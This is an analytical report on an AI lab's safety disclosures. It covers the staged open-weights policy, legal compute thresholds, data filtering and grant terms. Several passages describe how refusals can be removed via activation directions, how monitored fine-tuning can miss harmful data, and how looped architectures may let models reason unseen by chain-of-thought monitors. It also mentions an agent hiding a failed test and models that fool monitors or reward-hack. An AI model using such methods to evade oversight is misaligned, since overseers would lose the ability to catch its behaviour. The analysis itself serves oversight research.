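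The founding pledge had no deadline, so the lab could still keep it. But the lab would lose little by publishing the spec, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both published theirs. Security concerns don't easily explain the delay, since a spec can leave out technical details of dangerous subjects. Of everything missing from the release, the spec is the clearest example of the lab not yet doing what it said it would.

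### Training compute and legal duties

The law probably required the lab to publish some of this, and required disclosures are weaker evidence of its priorities than voluntary ones. What several of the relevant laws require depends on how much computation was used to train the model. The lab has not given a figure, but anyone can estimate it from the model's size and the amount of training data.

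Processing a token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition for each active weight. The backward pass takes about twice as much again. This gives six operations per active weight per token, so the total for Inkling's pretraining is

6 × (41 × 10⁹) × (45 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations

The estimate leaves out part of the attention computation and all the training after pretraining. The later training probably adds little. If the 30 million RL attempts averaged 20,000 tokens, generating them and training on them would take about 2 × 10²³ operations, or 2% of the total.

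The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Inkling seems to be about 10% over that threshold, so a different counting method could put it under. Inkling-Small is almost certainly under, because a model with 12 billion active parameters would need about 139 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, three times as many as Inkling's pretraining used.

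A company whose model exceeds the threshold must notify the European Commission, test the model (including with adversarial testing), reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. It may argue that its model is not that dangerous despite its size, and the lab's claim that Inkling is well below the frontier would support that argument. Thinking Machines recorded that it placed Inkling on the EU market on 15 July 2026, but did not state in its release documents whether it had notified the Commission. It stated on the EU form that it had not signed the Code of Practice for general-purpose models. Signing is voluntary, and a company that doesn't sign can show by other means that it complies.

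If the presumption applies, the Act required some of the lab's red-teaming, but it does not generally require companies to publish the results. The main public disclosure it requires, including for open-weight models, is a summary of training content. Parts of Inkling's model card may also serve a legal purpose, since headings such as "Methods of distribution" and "Curation methodologies" closely resemble those in the EU's documentation form for models.

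California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires much more public disclosure about safety, but only for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Inkling's training used about a ninth of that. Developers above the cutoff must publish a report with each new model, and those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in 2027, uses the same compute cutoff. Unless the lab has trained a much larger model, neither law would have required it to publish the thresholds and test results missing from Inkling's release.

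Another California law, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI to describe their training data, whatever the size of the model. The headings on the data page that Willison criticised match the law's list almost item by item, including "aggregate consumer information", so the page looks like an effort to meet its requirements. Thinking Machines appears to have voluntarily published the refusal scores, the names of the four testers and the account of the versions trained to comply.

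## The case for open weights and the staged-release policy (July to November 2026)

On 10 July 2026, five days before it released Inkling, Thinking Machines published *The Future Worth Building Is Human*, an essay about who should control AI. The essay gives the lab's reasons for giving people AI models they can own and change, but it does not explain how to decide whether a particular model is safe to release. The lab addressed that question on 31 July in a policy post, *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, after it had published the weights of both first-generation models. In November it applied the policy to a much stronger model, Inkling 2 Small.

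### The argument for many models

The essay begins with Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument that central planners fail because much of the knowledge an economy runs on is local, short-lived and held by people who gained it through their work. The lab's examples are a chef working out a new recipe and a shopkeeper rearranging goods and prices. They could not write down everything they know, and that knowledge changes as customers respond. A model that a company trains once and then freezes will lack such knowledge, however intelligent it is.

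Thinking Machines accepts that some fields do not work this way. The strongest chess programs learned by playing against themselves, and AI now solves long-standing mathematical problems on its own. In both fields, the goal is fixed and easy to state, and the machine has access to all the relevant information. The lab argues that most work lacks these features, so an AI system has to learn from the people doing the work and keep learning as the work changes.

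It then applies the same reasoning to values. A few companies decide how most AI systems behave. Each uses its last model to write training data for the next and to score the next one's answers, so a model's traits pass to its successors and reach every user. Even if a company does this well, somebody could seize the power it has from controlling so many people's AI. The lab also cites *The Intelligence Curse*, which warns that governments and companies would have less reason to look after people if AI did most of the work.

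The lab wants owners to put their values into a model's weights through fine-tuning. It argues that giving a central model those values in a prompt changes its surface behaviour but not its core behaviour. If a developer let prompts change the core behaviour, attackers could use prompts to change it too. The lab hopes fine-tuning will produce many AI systems, trained in different places, that compete and disagree with one another.

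### Objections to the argument

Hayek argued that no planner could gather everybody's local knowledge, but that doesn't mean people must always be the ones who hold it. An AI system that handles a shop's orders, watches its shelves and talks to its customers could pick up local knowledge itself. Copies in a thousand shops could each learn something different, so the knowledge would still be dispersed, but among machines instead of people.

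The lab's own products also give some reason to doubt that people will stay necessary. Software projects have changing goals and plenty of hidden information, so by the essay's reasoning they should need people throughout. Yet the lab trained Inkling 2 Small on hundreds of thousands of long coding tasks. It named long autonomous work as the area of greatest improvement, although the essay had criticised the industry for measuring progress by how long a model can work alone.

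The two halves of the argument are also in tension, because the argument from knowledge depends on people remaining necessary, while the argument from power is most urgent if they do not. If AI can do nearly all valuable work, a shopkeeper with a customised model must still compete with companies that own far more computers, and customisation alone would give the shopkeeper little bargaining power. The lab answers that the outcome isn't fixed, and that developers can choose to build AI that works better with people than without them. This might hold for a while, but companies would have a strong reason to drop the human partner once AI did better alone.

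Customised models can also share an origin. Everyone who fine-tunes Inkling starts from behaviour the lab chose, using a spec it does not appear to have published. Inkling learned partly from answers written by Kimi K2.5, and a preview of Inkling-Small learned from Inkling, so the lab's own models could inherit traits in the way it warns about. An owner can train out an unwanted trait, but only after noticing it. The owner will often be an employer, whose values may differ from those of its staff and customers.

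Customising a model doesn't require public weights either. Tinker already lets customers fine-tune a model that stays on the lab's servers. Downloading the weights gives customers more independence from the host, which can raise its prices, change its rules or retire a model, as the lab did with its Llama models in June. That independence benefits owners and connects the essay's argument to open weights more directly than the points about knowledge do.

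Thinking Machines concedes that people who can shape a model deeply can also shape it for harm. It cites the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that the useful and harmful sides of technology are too close together to separate. The lab promises to research ways of making models safer without taking away ownership, but the essay sets no limit on what owners may do.

The comparison with free markets is weakest for rare, catastrophic misuse. A bad restaurant loses its customers, and the damage is small. If one owner in a million trained a model to help make a dangerous virus, the good behaviour of all the others would not cancel the harm. A variety of models protects against one company's mistaken values, but it protects against such misuse only if other people can use their models to build defences in time.

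The lab also profits from this vision, because it sells fine-tuning. When Inkling launched, Axios described the lab as focusing on customisation instead of trying to beat OpenAI and Anthropic on benchmarks. The essay acknowledges this financial interest and presents it as an advantage, because a lab that earns money from customisation gains when its customers stay distinctive.

### Interaction models

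If people are to keep shaping what AI does, they need a good way to communicate with it. Thinking Machines considers a text box followed by a long wait too narrow and too slow. People working together interrupt, gesture and change their minds aloud. The lab proposes what it calls interaction models, and it previewed one in May 2026. These models handle live exchanges in several media themselves, without separate software to manage the conversation. The lab expects the training that makes such a model more intelligent to make it a better collaborator too.

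Live interaction could make a model safer in ordinary use, because a person who can interrupt may catch a mistake while it is still small. But it does nothing to stop a user who wants a harmful result. A system that talks in real time might also encourage emotional dependence, one of the problems the lab tested for in Inkling. The essay reports no safety tests of interaction models.

### How the staged-release policy works

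The policy of 31 July makes the release of weights depend on the model and on how ready defenders are. Thinking Machines asks which harmful tasks the model can complete, how easily people can get and use it, and what happens if someone removes its safeguards. The lab also asks whether organisations can fix their software early or catch attacks in progress, and whether researchers have had time to build defensive tools that use AI. A model could therefore be too dangerous to release now but acceptable a year later, once defenders had repaired the flaws it could find.

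The difficulty is that defenders prepare by working with capable models, while every widening of access also lets in people who might misuse them. The lab's answer is to widen access in steps, each with its own purpose:

| Type of access | Who gets it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted use | Defenders | Find and fix weaknesses before attackers have the model |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Vetted defenders | Build tools that detect and block attacks |
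| The model's weights and internal workings | Vetted safety researchers | Learn how safeguards fail and what the model can do without them |
| Monitored hosted use | The public | See how people misuse the model while the lab can still step in |
| Downloadable weights | Everyone | Let people own, run and change the model themselves |

The lab took the idea of early access for defenders from Anthropic. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, and Anthropic gave a small group of trusted organisations access first. The lab's examples for hosted fine-tuning include a team that fine-tuned a model to find and repair software flaws and won a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency.

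The case for giving researchers full access rests on earlier discoveries. A model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, called activations. Researchers studying open weights found that they could remove a model's refusals by suppressing a single direction in those activations. They also found that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply, so a model that has begun to comply tends to continue. These discoveries help attackers too, but developers need them to fix the weaknesses.

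The lab can reverse some steps more easily than others. It can end hosted use or stop new fine-tuning jobs within minutes. It has less control once a researcher has a copy of the weights, because one leak would have the same effect as a public release. The lab could reduce that risk by running outside researchers' experiments on its own machines. The policy does not specify which arrangement the lab would use.

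Evidence from the monitored stage is also limited because a careful attacker who knows the weights will soon be public has good reason to wait and do the dangerous work unobserved. Finding little misuse during this stage would show that few people misuse the model carelessly, but it would be weak evidence of what the most dangerous users will do later. Monitoring hosted fine-tuning can also miss harmful training data that looks harmless, as the covert fine-tuning experiment on GPT-4 showed.

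### What the policy leaves open

At each step, the lab plans to "choose the most open option the evidence supports". It also wrote that the stages are not a fixed sequence that automatically ends with published weights. The effect of both statements depends on how much evidence the lab requires, which it doesn't specify in the policy. Two companies could apply the same rule to the same test results and reach different decisions about whether to publish the weights.

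Thinking Machines called the post a high-level framework and listed the questions it had not settled:

- how strong the evidence must be before the lab widens access
- what the lab should do when the evidence is uncertain
- which new abilities, or new ways of reaching a model, should make it pause
- how to tell whether defenders are prepared

These are most of the questions a safety framework has to cover. The lab promised a more detailed document on evaluations, access criteria and stop conditions, but gave no date. When it launched Inkling 2 Small in November, it still cited the July post as its approach, which suggests the fuller framework had not yet replaced it.

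The policy appeared after the first releases, but it may describe how the lab was already thinking. Inkling-Small, for example, spent two weeks as a preview, which resembles a short version of the policy's stages.

### Can a developer leave dangerous knowledge out?

Staged release delays attackers' access to the weights but does not make the weights less dangerous. To make them safer, Thinking Machines hopes to keep some dangerous abilities from developing during training. It questions the common assumption that such abilities arrive automatically as models become more intelligent. It argues that much of the relevant knowledge in biology consists of specific experimental findings, such as protocols, reagents and conditions, which a model learns from particular documents and could not easily work out by reasoning. If a developer removed those documents before pretraining, the model might stay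 just as useful for everything else.

Leaving the documents out of training would have an important advantage over refusals. An attacker can remove refusals by fine-tuning, but would have to supply the material the model never read.

The lab cites two papers from 2025, *Deep Ignorance* by O'Brien and colleagues and *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* by Chen and colleagues. In these papers, removing documents related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data lowered models' scores on tests of harmful ability and left unrelated abilities intact. The lab says these results show early promise, but acknowledges that a capable model might deduce the information that was removed. That risk grows as models improve, so the results may not hold for later models.

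The filtering is also hard to do well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a collection of 10 billion documents contains 100,000 dangerous ones. A filter that catches 95% of the dangerous documents and wrongly removes 0.1% of the harmless ones would discard about 10 million harmless documents and still leave 5,000 dangerous ones. Many of the discarded harmless documents would probably be ordinary biology and chemistry, which most resemble the dangerous ones. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* adds that labelling the documents takes scarce expertise, that the effect of any one document is hard to predict, and that the filter may miss paraphrased or disguised text.

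Filtering can't stop a model from using a document that a user puts in the prompt or that the model finds online. It helps most against people who don't know which documents they need. It seems less suited to cyberattacks, because repairing a software flaw takes much of the same knowledge as exploiting one. For that risk, the lab instead proposes strengthening skills that mainly help defenders, such as detecting attacks and hardening systems, and then measuring how much the same training helps attackers.

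### Inkling 2 Small: the policy in use

Thinking Machines released Inkling 2 Small on 5 November 2026 for hosted use and fine-tuning on Tinker, with closed weights. The model has 594 billion parameters, more than twice as many as Inkling-Small, and uses 17 billion for each token. The lab planned to publish the weights under the Apache 2.0 licence the following week, after outside testers had finished their safety tests and red-teaming.

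Customers could fine-tune Inkling 2 Small during this period, but they could not download the fine-tuned models until the lab released the weights. Tinker usually allowed such downloads, which let customers take their models beyond the lab's oversight. Withholding them kept every version of Inkling 2 Small on servers the lab controlled.

In other respects the lab moved faster than its policy suggests. It opened hosted use and fine-tuning to the public at the same time, before the outside tests were complete, so the full results could not inform either decision. Before that, it had let programmers on OpenCode, a coding tool, use early versions under the name Fledge-Alpha to see how the model handled real work. This order of events is easier to defend than it would have been for published weights, because the lab could still withdraw hosted access.

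The remaining tests could have stopped the release, because the lab had not yet given out the weights. However, it announced the expected release week before the testers had finished, so it evidently did not expect a serious problem. The July policy contains no stop conditions, so the lab's leaders would have had to decide whether a bad result justified a delay. A week is also too short to fix a serious fault in a model of this size and carefully repeat the tests. The lab could have postponed the release, and Artificial Analysis listed the date as unconfirmed.

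A week is also a short time for defenders, because a large organisation may need longer just to test and install a software update. If the model had been able to find many new flaws, defenders could have used a week-long hosted stage to find some of them, but probably could not have repaired them everywhere.

### How close it came to the leading models

The short hosted stage matters less if the model was well behind the frontier, as it was on general tests. It scored 31 on the Artificial Analysis index, the same as Gemini 3.8 Flash, which belongs to Google's lighter and faster Flash line. Google's much stronger Gemini 4 Carbon had taken first place on that index a week earlier.

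Results on individual tests were uneven. On FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a project's maintainer would accept a model's code, Inkling 2 Small scored 25%, against 11% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 at a medium effort setting. On the command-line test Terminal-Bench 4.0, Inkling 2 Small scored 13% against Sonnet's 30%. On a test of research-level physics, it scored 56%, up from Inkling-Small's 34% but below Gemini 3.8 Flash's 65%.

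Inkling 2 Small came closer to the leading models on a narrower task. Thinking Machines gave several models ten hours to speed up GPU kernels in a test of 69 problems. Inkling 2 Small solved an average of 54.25 over four attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 63 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 60. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, solved 60.5, so publishing Inkling 2 Small would not give the public a new level of ability at this task.

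That supports the lab's marginal-risk argument for one kind of engineering work. It provides little evidence about biological weapons, where specialist knowledge may matter more. The gap between Inkling-Small and its successor is too large for the July tests to replace new ones.

The model's size limits who could use the weights. Even compressed to half a byte each, its 594 billion weights would fill about 300 gigabytes, too much for an ordinary home computer. Someone wanting to misuse the model privately would have to rent or own a server.

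### Inkling 2 Mini and reasoning that nobody can read

Two weeks later, on 20 November, the lab released a model small enough to avoid that obstacle. Inkling 2 Mini has 26.4 billion parameters, so at half a byte each, its weights take up about 13 gigabytes. *Inkling 2 Mini runs on a laptop and built a flight sim* (Constantin, 2026) describes the model's use on a laptop during a flight.

The lab published Mini's weights at launch. The July policy allows this, since it does not require every model to pass through every stage, and Mini is less capable than Inkling 2 Small. Mini scores 20 on the same index, compared with 31 for Inkling 2 Small, according to Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026). But accessibility also matters under the policy, and no host can notice misuse of a model that runs on a laptop without an internet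 connection.

Mini's design raises a separate safety question. In most language models, the numbers representing a token pass once through a stack of layers. Mini is a looped transformer, which runs some layers more than once. It has 24 layers, and for each token the middle 12 run three times and the other 12 run once, making 12 + (3 × 12) = 48 layer passes. Mini therefore has the depth of a 48-layer network but stores only 24 layers.

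Mini saves memory by reusing weights. It uses 3.1 billion different weights for each text token, or 5.4 billion if repeated passes are counted separately. Artificial Analysis found that it matched Qwen3.8 27B, which has about five times as many active parameters, and cost $0.59 per task on the index, compared with $3.53 for Qwen.

The extra passes let the model do more work before it writes each token, which could weaken monitoring of its written reasoning, or chain of thought. This monitoring works partly because a model has a limited number of steps to compute each token, so to solve a long problem it has to write down intermediate results, where a monitor can see them, and read them back. With more steps per token, it can solve more problems without writing those results down.

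Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a way to estimate how much step-by-step computation a model can do without putting any of it into words, based on a measure from Google DeepMind. Redwood also wants AI companies to disclose how far their designs allow such hidden reasoning. Counting layers gives only a crude version of the measure, but by that count looping doubles Mini's depth from 24 to 48. Outsiders can make this estimate because the numbers of layers and loops are public.

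Another way to check is to see which problems a model can solve when it must answer immediately. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates how long each question takes a person with a calculator, paper and pencil. A model's time horizon is the length at which it gets half of the questions right without written reasoning. The researchers have human timings for some questions and use estimates from Claude Opus 4.7 for the others. As a second measure of difficulty, they count the reasoning tokens that o3-mini, an older OpenAI model, uses in its shortest successful attempt out of eight.

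Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* reports horizons of 16 to 37 seconds on this kind of test. The lab tested a research variant, not the released model, so Mini's own figure may differ. If the range carries over, Mini would usually fail a problem that takes a person several minutes unless it wrote down some of its reasoning. A monitor would therefore have some written reasoning to read for most long or complicated tasks.

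The range from 16 to 37 seconds is still wide compared with other models. The forum post *Tentative claim* cites a study of 35 open-weight models in which doubling the horizon took about 4.2 times as many parameters. On that trend, going from 16 to 37 seconds would require a model between five and six times as large. *Tentative claim* describes an initial fear that looping could make monitoring almost useless, then rejects that framing as wrong. In the revised view, reaching the danger point would be like multiplying a model's parameters by about 100,000, and looping could supply only a small part of that increase. On the study's trend, the full increase would double the horizon eight times, from half a minute to about two hours.

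A model with a short horizon can still be hard to monitor. The test uses problems with known answers, and some bad decisions take very little thought. A coding agent could decide to hide a failed test with only a few seconds' worth of reasoning, and never mention it. A monitor also needs to understand what a model writes, and Inkling's written reasoning had become clipped during RL.

Looped models were already controversial because of rumours about GPT-6 Astra. Raschka described claims that Astra was hiding its reasoning, and questioned whether looping had anything to do with it. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* argues that total depth matters more than whether a model reaches it by looping. A 32-layer model that runs twice should be no harder to monitor than a 64-layer model that runs once, and may be slightly easier, because repeating the same weights limits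 what the model can compute.

The same post raises the concern that a company could train a model to use many loops, run it with only a few, and increase the number later under competitive pressure. The concern is greater with open weights, because anyone who downloads Mini can try running its middle layers more than three times without telling anyone. More loops might make the model worse if it wasn't trained with that many, but further fine-tuning might fix that. Published monitoring results therefore apply only to the model's normal number of loops, and a company that changes that number should repeat the tests.

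### The safety research grants

Many of the questions the policy leaves open need research, and in August 2026 Thinking Machines announced grants of up to $50,000 each in Tinker credits for outside safety research on open-weight models. At the prices the lab listed that autumn, $50,000 would pay for about 114 billion training tokens on Qwen3-8B, or 1.6 billion on Kimi K3.1 Pro. That is enough for a large series of experiments on a small model. The grants do not cover salaries, and universities may not deduct overheads from them.

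Several of the suggested topics follow from the policy. One is whether developers can build safeguards that survive fine-tuning, including deliberate attempts to remove them. Another is how quickly safeguards break down as an attacker uses more time, data or computation. The lab also asked for better filters for dangerous training data and for ways to distinguish abilities a model lacks from abilities it has but doesn't display. If researchers could predict these results from small experiments, developers could judge a large model's risks earlier.

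Other topics concern misbehaviour that nobody intended. The lab wants to know when training on a narrow task makes a model generally misaligned, as it did in the experiments by Betley and colleagues, and whether this can happen accidentally with ordinary business data. It also suggested work on reward hacking, in which a model learns to get a high score without doing the intended task, and on models that learn to fool the systems monitoring them.

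The grants appear to exclude staff of government AI safety institutes. Under the programme's terms, dated 24 August, Thinking Machines excludes paid employees of government bodies other than accredited academic institutions. The lab chooses the recipients at its sole discretion and need not keep their proposals confidential.

Recipients keep ownership of their research, and the lab encourages them to publish it. Anything they publish must carry an open licence so that others can build on it. In return, the lab receives a permanent right to use the work for any legal purpose, including training its models and improving its products. Most academic researchers give up little under these terms, since they keep ownership and the results are meant to be public anyway.

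The lab's right to approve publications is more troubling. A recipient must send the lab a copy and get its written approval before publishing work that uses or builds on the lab's materials or mentions the lab. Those materials include any component of the lab's services, so the rule could cover nearly every experiment on Tinker. The terms set no deadline for the lab to answer and don't limit its reasons for refusing. A recipient who found that Inkling's safeguards fail easily would need the lab's permission to publish the finding.

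A review before publication can serve a good purpose, such as keeping instructions for a dangerous attack out of a paper. A narrower rule could have done this by giving the lab 30 days to object to specific hazardous details. A university may be able to negotiate such a rule, because a separate agreement with the lab would override the standard terms where the two conflict. Researchers who can pay for the hardware can avoid the review condition by downloading Inkling and testing it elsewhere without a grant.

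## Is openness about infrastructure evidence of safety commitment?

By December 2026, Thinking Machines had explained in detail how to make a model's answers repeatable and how to fine-tune a model cheaply, but it had explained much less about how it made its own models safe. Its openness about infrastructure and training is only slight evidence of a commitment to safety, because a lab with no interest in safety would have had almost as much reason to publish the same work.

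### What commitment means

A lab is committed to safety to the extent that it will give up other things for it, such as money, time, customers or control over its own decisions. A lab might be committed enough to accept a week's delay to finish a safety test, but not a year's.

Openness means telling outsiders how the lab works, which a lab can do without ever having given up anything for safety. And a lab that is committed to safety may be secretive, for instance to keep a powerful training method from careless competitors.

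Competence is also different from commitment to safety. Horace He's work on nondeterminism took considerable skill. A lab without such skill could spend heavily on safety and still release a dangerous model, but a lab that only wants faster and more stable training needs the same skill.

Stating concern takes the least effort of all. In June 2026, Murati argued that the AI industry has too few structural checks, as Dina reported. She may well believe it, but she could have said it without changing how her company releases models.

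### Costly signals

Outsiders can't see how much a lab would sacrifice for safety, so they have to infer it from what the lab does. The economist Michael Spence analysed a similar problem in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), in which an employer can't tell which applicants are productive before hiring them.

In Spence's simplest example, some workers produce 1 unit of value and others produce 2. Education doesn't make anyone more productive, but a level of education *y* costs the more productive workers *y*/2 and the others *y*. The employer pays 2 to anyone whose education reaches a certain level, *y*\*, and 1 to everyone else.

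If *y*\* is 1.5, the education costs a less productive worker 1.5, which is more than the raise, so that worker skips it. It costs a productive worker 0.75, so that worker gets the education. The employer can then trust education as a signal of productivity, even though it taught nobody anything useful. The same is true for any *y*\* between 1 and 2.

Education works as a signal because it costs one group more than the other. If it cost everyone 0.75, everyone would get it and the employer would learn nothing. Similarly, a good research post may take skilled engineers weeks to write, but it would take just as long at a lab that was indifferent to safety.

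In Spence's model, education is easier for more able workers, but delaying a release may cost a committed AI lab as much revenue as it costs an indifferent one. The committed lab is more willing to delay because it places more value on avoiding the harm.

A likelihood ratio expresses how much an act reveals. It is the probability that a committed lab would do something, divided by the probability that an indifferent lab would do it. Multiplying the odds someone gave beforehand by this ratio gives the new odds:

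odds after = odds before × P(act if committed) / P(act if indifferent)

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a lab is equally likely to be committed to safety or indifferent to it, and that a committed lab has an 88% chance of publishing posts about infrastructure, while an indifferent lab has an 80% chance. Seeing such posts multiplies the odds that the lab is committed by 88/80, or 1.1, which raises the probability from 50% to 1.1/2.1, or about 52%.

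Now suppose the lab postpones a profitable release because of a worrying test result. If a committed lab had a 60% chance of doing this and an indifferent lab had a 20% chance, the ratio would be 3. The same person should then go from 50% to 75% confidence that the lab is committed.

After the first few, each additional post of the same sort should add very little evidence, because a single decision to run a research blog can explain them all. Seven independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.1, would have a combined ratio of 1.1⁷, or about 1.95, and would raise the probability from 50% to 66%, but seven similar posts should raise it less.

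### What the lab has published

By December 2026, the lab's research blog, Connectionism, had published at least seven posts that present research or an argument, excluding model cards, documentation, and announcements of products, models and grants. Each post is classified here by the main question the lab set out to answer, so *LoRA Without Regret* counts as a post about training, although safety researchers can use its results.

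| Date | Post | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 10 September 2025 | *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* | Infrastructure |
| 26 September 2025 | *Modular Manifolds* | Training methods |
| 29 September 2025 | *LoRA Without Regret* | Training methods |
| 27 October 2025 | *On-Policy Distillation* | Training methods |
| May 2026 | Preview of interaction models | Interaction |
| 10 July 2026 | *The Future Worth Building Is Human* | Who should control AI |
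| 31 July 2026 | *A Safe Path to Open Weights* | Safety |

The dates and authors given for the four 2025 posts come from Thinking Machines' own index. Only one of the seven is strictly about infrastructure, but the three on training methods raise the same issue. All four explain how to run or train models more reliably or cheaply, and none includes a measurement of whether a model behaved safely.

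A looser rule would change the totals only slightly. Counting the August 2026 announcement of safety research grants, which sets out open research questions, would bring the safety posts to two. Counting *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a guest post the lab filed under News, would bring the posts on training methods to four. In it, staff of Mantic, a Tinker customer, describe how they fine-tuned models for forecasting.

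The lab published its four technical posts within seven weeks in autumn 2025, when it had no model of its own to test or withhold. It therefore had few opportunities to make sacrifices for safety, so the lack of a safety post that year is weak evidence of indifference. The July 2026 safety post mainly states policy. It briefly describes how the lab and its outside testers examined Inkling, but gives no method that another developer could follow to build a safer model.

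### The case that openness is evidence

A lab that wanted to help outside safety researchers might well publish this sort of work. In experiments, Kadadekar found that batch-invariant kernels remove one source of error in refusal tests, and Stanford researchers used Tinker to make a model's written reasoning easier to monitor. Thinking Machines Lab also wrote on its founding page that scientists' understanding of the most advanced AI systems lags behind the systems' abilities, a reason for openness that many safety researchers would share.

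Publishing also lets outsiders check the lab's claims, and some have. Gond and colleagues measured how slow the lab's kernels were, Cankaya found exceptions to its account of nondeterminism, and Baseten's researchers found LoRA slightly but consistently worse than full fine-tuning. The lab risks its reputation by inviting such corrections.

The argument from habit is more relevant to safety. Researchers who are used to writing up their experiments, including awkward results, may expect the company to do the same with its safety tests. Some may have joined because the lab promised they could publish, and they might object or leave if it became secretive. On this view, an infrastructure post is evidence of a culture that will make it harder to hide a bad safety result later.

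Openness also gives up some of the lab's advantage over competitors, who can read its posts. LMSYS adopted the lab's kernels within two weeks. A company interested only in profit might have kept the kernels and the distillation recipe for its own use.

### The case against

The posts also bring commercial benefits, which could explain why the lab publishes them even if it had no concern for safety. They show talented engineers what they could work on at the lab and that they could publish it. They also advertise Tinker. The LoRA post appeared two days before the lab launched Tinker, which offers only LoRA, and Redwood Research presumed that this was why the lab had published it. Lu built his distillation experiments on Tinker's code. The lab also released the Tinker Cookbook, open-source software that, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), simplifies more than half a dozen common fine-tuning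 tasks on Tinker.

Thinking Machines wrote on its founding page that infrastructure was a top priority because research productivity "heavily depends" on it. The passage also mentions security, but the safety pledges are in a separate paragraph. The lab described its offer of free Tinker credits to universities as part of its commitment to "open and collaborative science". These are respectable aims, but neither involves giving something up for safety.

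Even an association with safety researchers can have commercial value. Redwood Research disclosed that it received early access to Tinker in exchange for reporting bugs and letting Thinking Machines name it in the launch announcement. Redwood also said it had no strong opinion on whether the product was good or bad for the world overall. The arrangement helped Redwood's research, but a company indifferent to safety would have been willing to make the same trade.

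A lab indifferent to safety would probably have published the same posts for their commercial benefits, so the likelihood ratio stays close to 1 whatever the authors intended. Those benefits don't show that the lab is indifferent to safety. Motives are often mixed, and it is quite possible that Schulman wanted both to sell fine-tuning and to help researchers who couldn't afford it.

The lab gave up some advantage over competitors by publishing its infrastructure work, but this adds little evidence of a commitment to safety. It received recruits, customers and outside improvements to its software in return, so a lab indifferent to safety could also have decided to publish.

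Other companies' records are a further reason for doubt, because they show that a company can be open about infrastructure and still release a model with weak safeguards. DeepSeek described its own batch-invariant kernels and publishes its models' weights, yet DeepSeek V4 Pro had the lowest score for resisting harmful requests in the lab's FORTRESS comparison. Anthropic keeps its weights closed, and its Claude Fable 5 had the highest score. Two companies can't establish a general pattern, though, and refusal scores measure a model's behaviour more than its developer's willingness to make sacrifices for safety.

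### Can openness make things worse?

Some people who worry about safety would prefer labs to publish less about training. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom thought that openness about safety measures and goals was plausibly good, but that openness about science and source code could bring competitors closer together. A developer that slows down for safety is more likely to lose a close race, so developers might drop any precaution that takes time or reduces performance.

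Bostrom's worry applies to the lab's posts to some extent, because Lu's distillation recipe lets a follower catch up more cheaply with whoever paid for the original RL run.

The lab's defenders can fairly reply that LoRA and on-policy distillation were already public. The largest companies probably learned little from the posts, while universities and small safety groups gained methods they could afford to use. The posts therefore probably sped up AI development only modestly, though nobody has measured the effect.

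Bostrom's argument affects the evidence even if the acceleration was small. Some committed labs would withhold capability research as a precaution, so commitment could make a lab less likely to publish it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 70% of committed labs and 80% of indifferent ones would publish such posts. The ratio is then 0.875, and the posts should lower the probability of commitment from 50% to 47%. Outsiders can't be sure whether the true ratio is slightly above or slightly below 1.

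Ordinary technical progress can also be mistaken for progress on safety. Ren and colleagues called this "safetywashing" in a 2024 paper of that name. They compared safety benchmark scores across dozens of models and found that many correlated strongly with general ability. A developer could raise its score on such a benchmark just by building a more capable model, then present the improvement as safety work.

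Thinking Machines has mostly presented its technical posts as contributions to science, training and access, not as evidence of its commitment to safety. Readers could still mistakenly count those posts toward the lab's safety pledges.

### Did the habit of disclosure extend to safety?

Outsiders can test the argument from habit. If publishing about infrastructure creates a culture of disclosure, the lab should report its safety work about as fully as its technical work, including results that make it look bad.

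Thinking Machines has published unflattering results about its models' general abilities. In July 2026 it wrote that Inkling was not the strongest model available. When it released Inkling 2 Small in November, it published a table comparing the model with four others on six coding and research tests. On each test, at least one rival scored higher. On a test of scientific work at the command line, Inkling 2 Small scored 5.7%, compared with 12.9% for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash. If the company had only wanted to impress customers, it could have left some of those tests out.

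The lab's disclosures about safety are less complete than those about infrastructure. The refusal scores and the account of Inkling's testing, which it apparently published voluntarily, are better evidence of commitment than a post about kernels, because they gave critics specific things to question. But the lab has not published the scores for dangerous abilities, the model spec or the methods for training refusals.

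Security may justify some of these omissions, and a young company releasing its first model may have had little time to write up its safety methods. Neither reason explains the missing spec. So far, the company seems to be only partly open about safety, which is less than one would expect if the argument were right.

### What outside ratings cover

The best-known comparative ratings of AI companies don't cover the lab, so they offer little help. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI, graded eight companies in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026): Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Anthropic received the highest overall grade and led in five of the six areas.

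The Future of Life Institute asks companies about what its reviewers consider relevant to safety. Its survey has 16 questions on whistleblowing policies, six on outside testing before release, three on how companies use models internally, and nine on safety practices, frameworks and teams. It has no heading for infrastructure or training efficiency. Thinking Machines could answer all 34 questions on its website without waiting for an invitation, and outsiders could then compare its answers with those of larger companies.

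Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (December 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of transparency. It came out seven months before Inkling, so it does not assess how openly the lab released its own models. The AI Accountability Lab graded Thinking Machines, but only on the summary of training content that EU law requires, which covers data and not safety.

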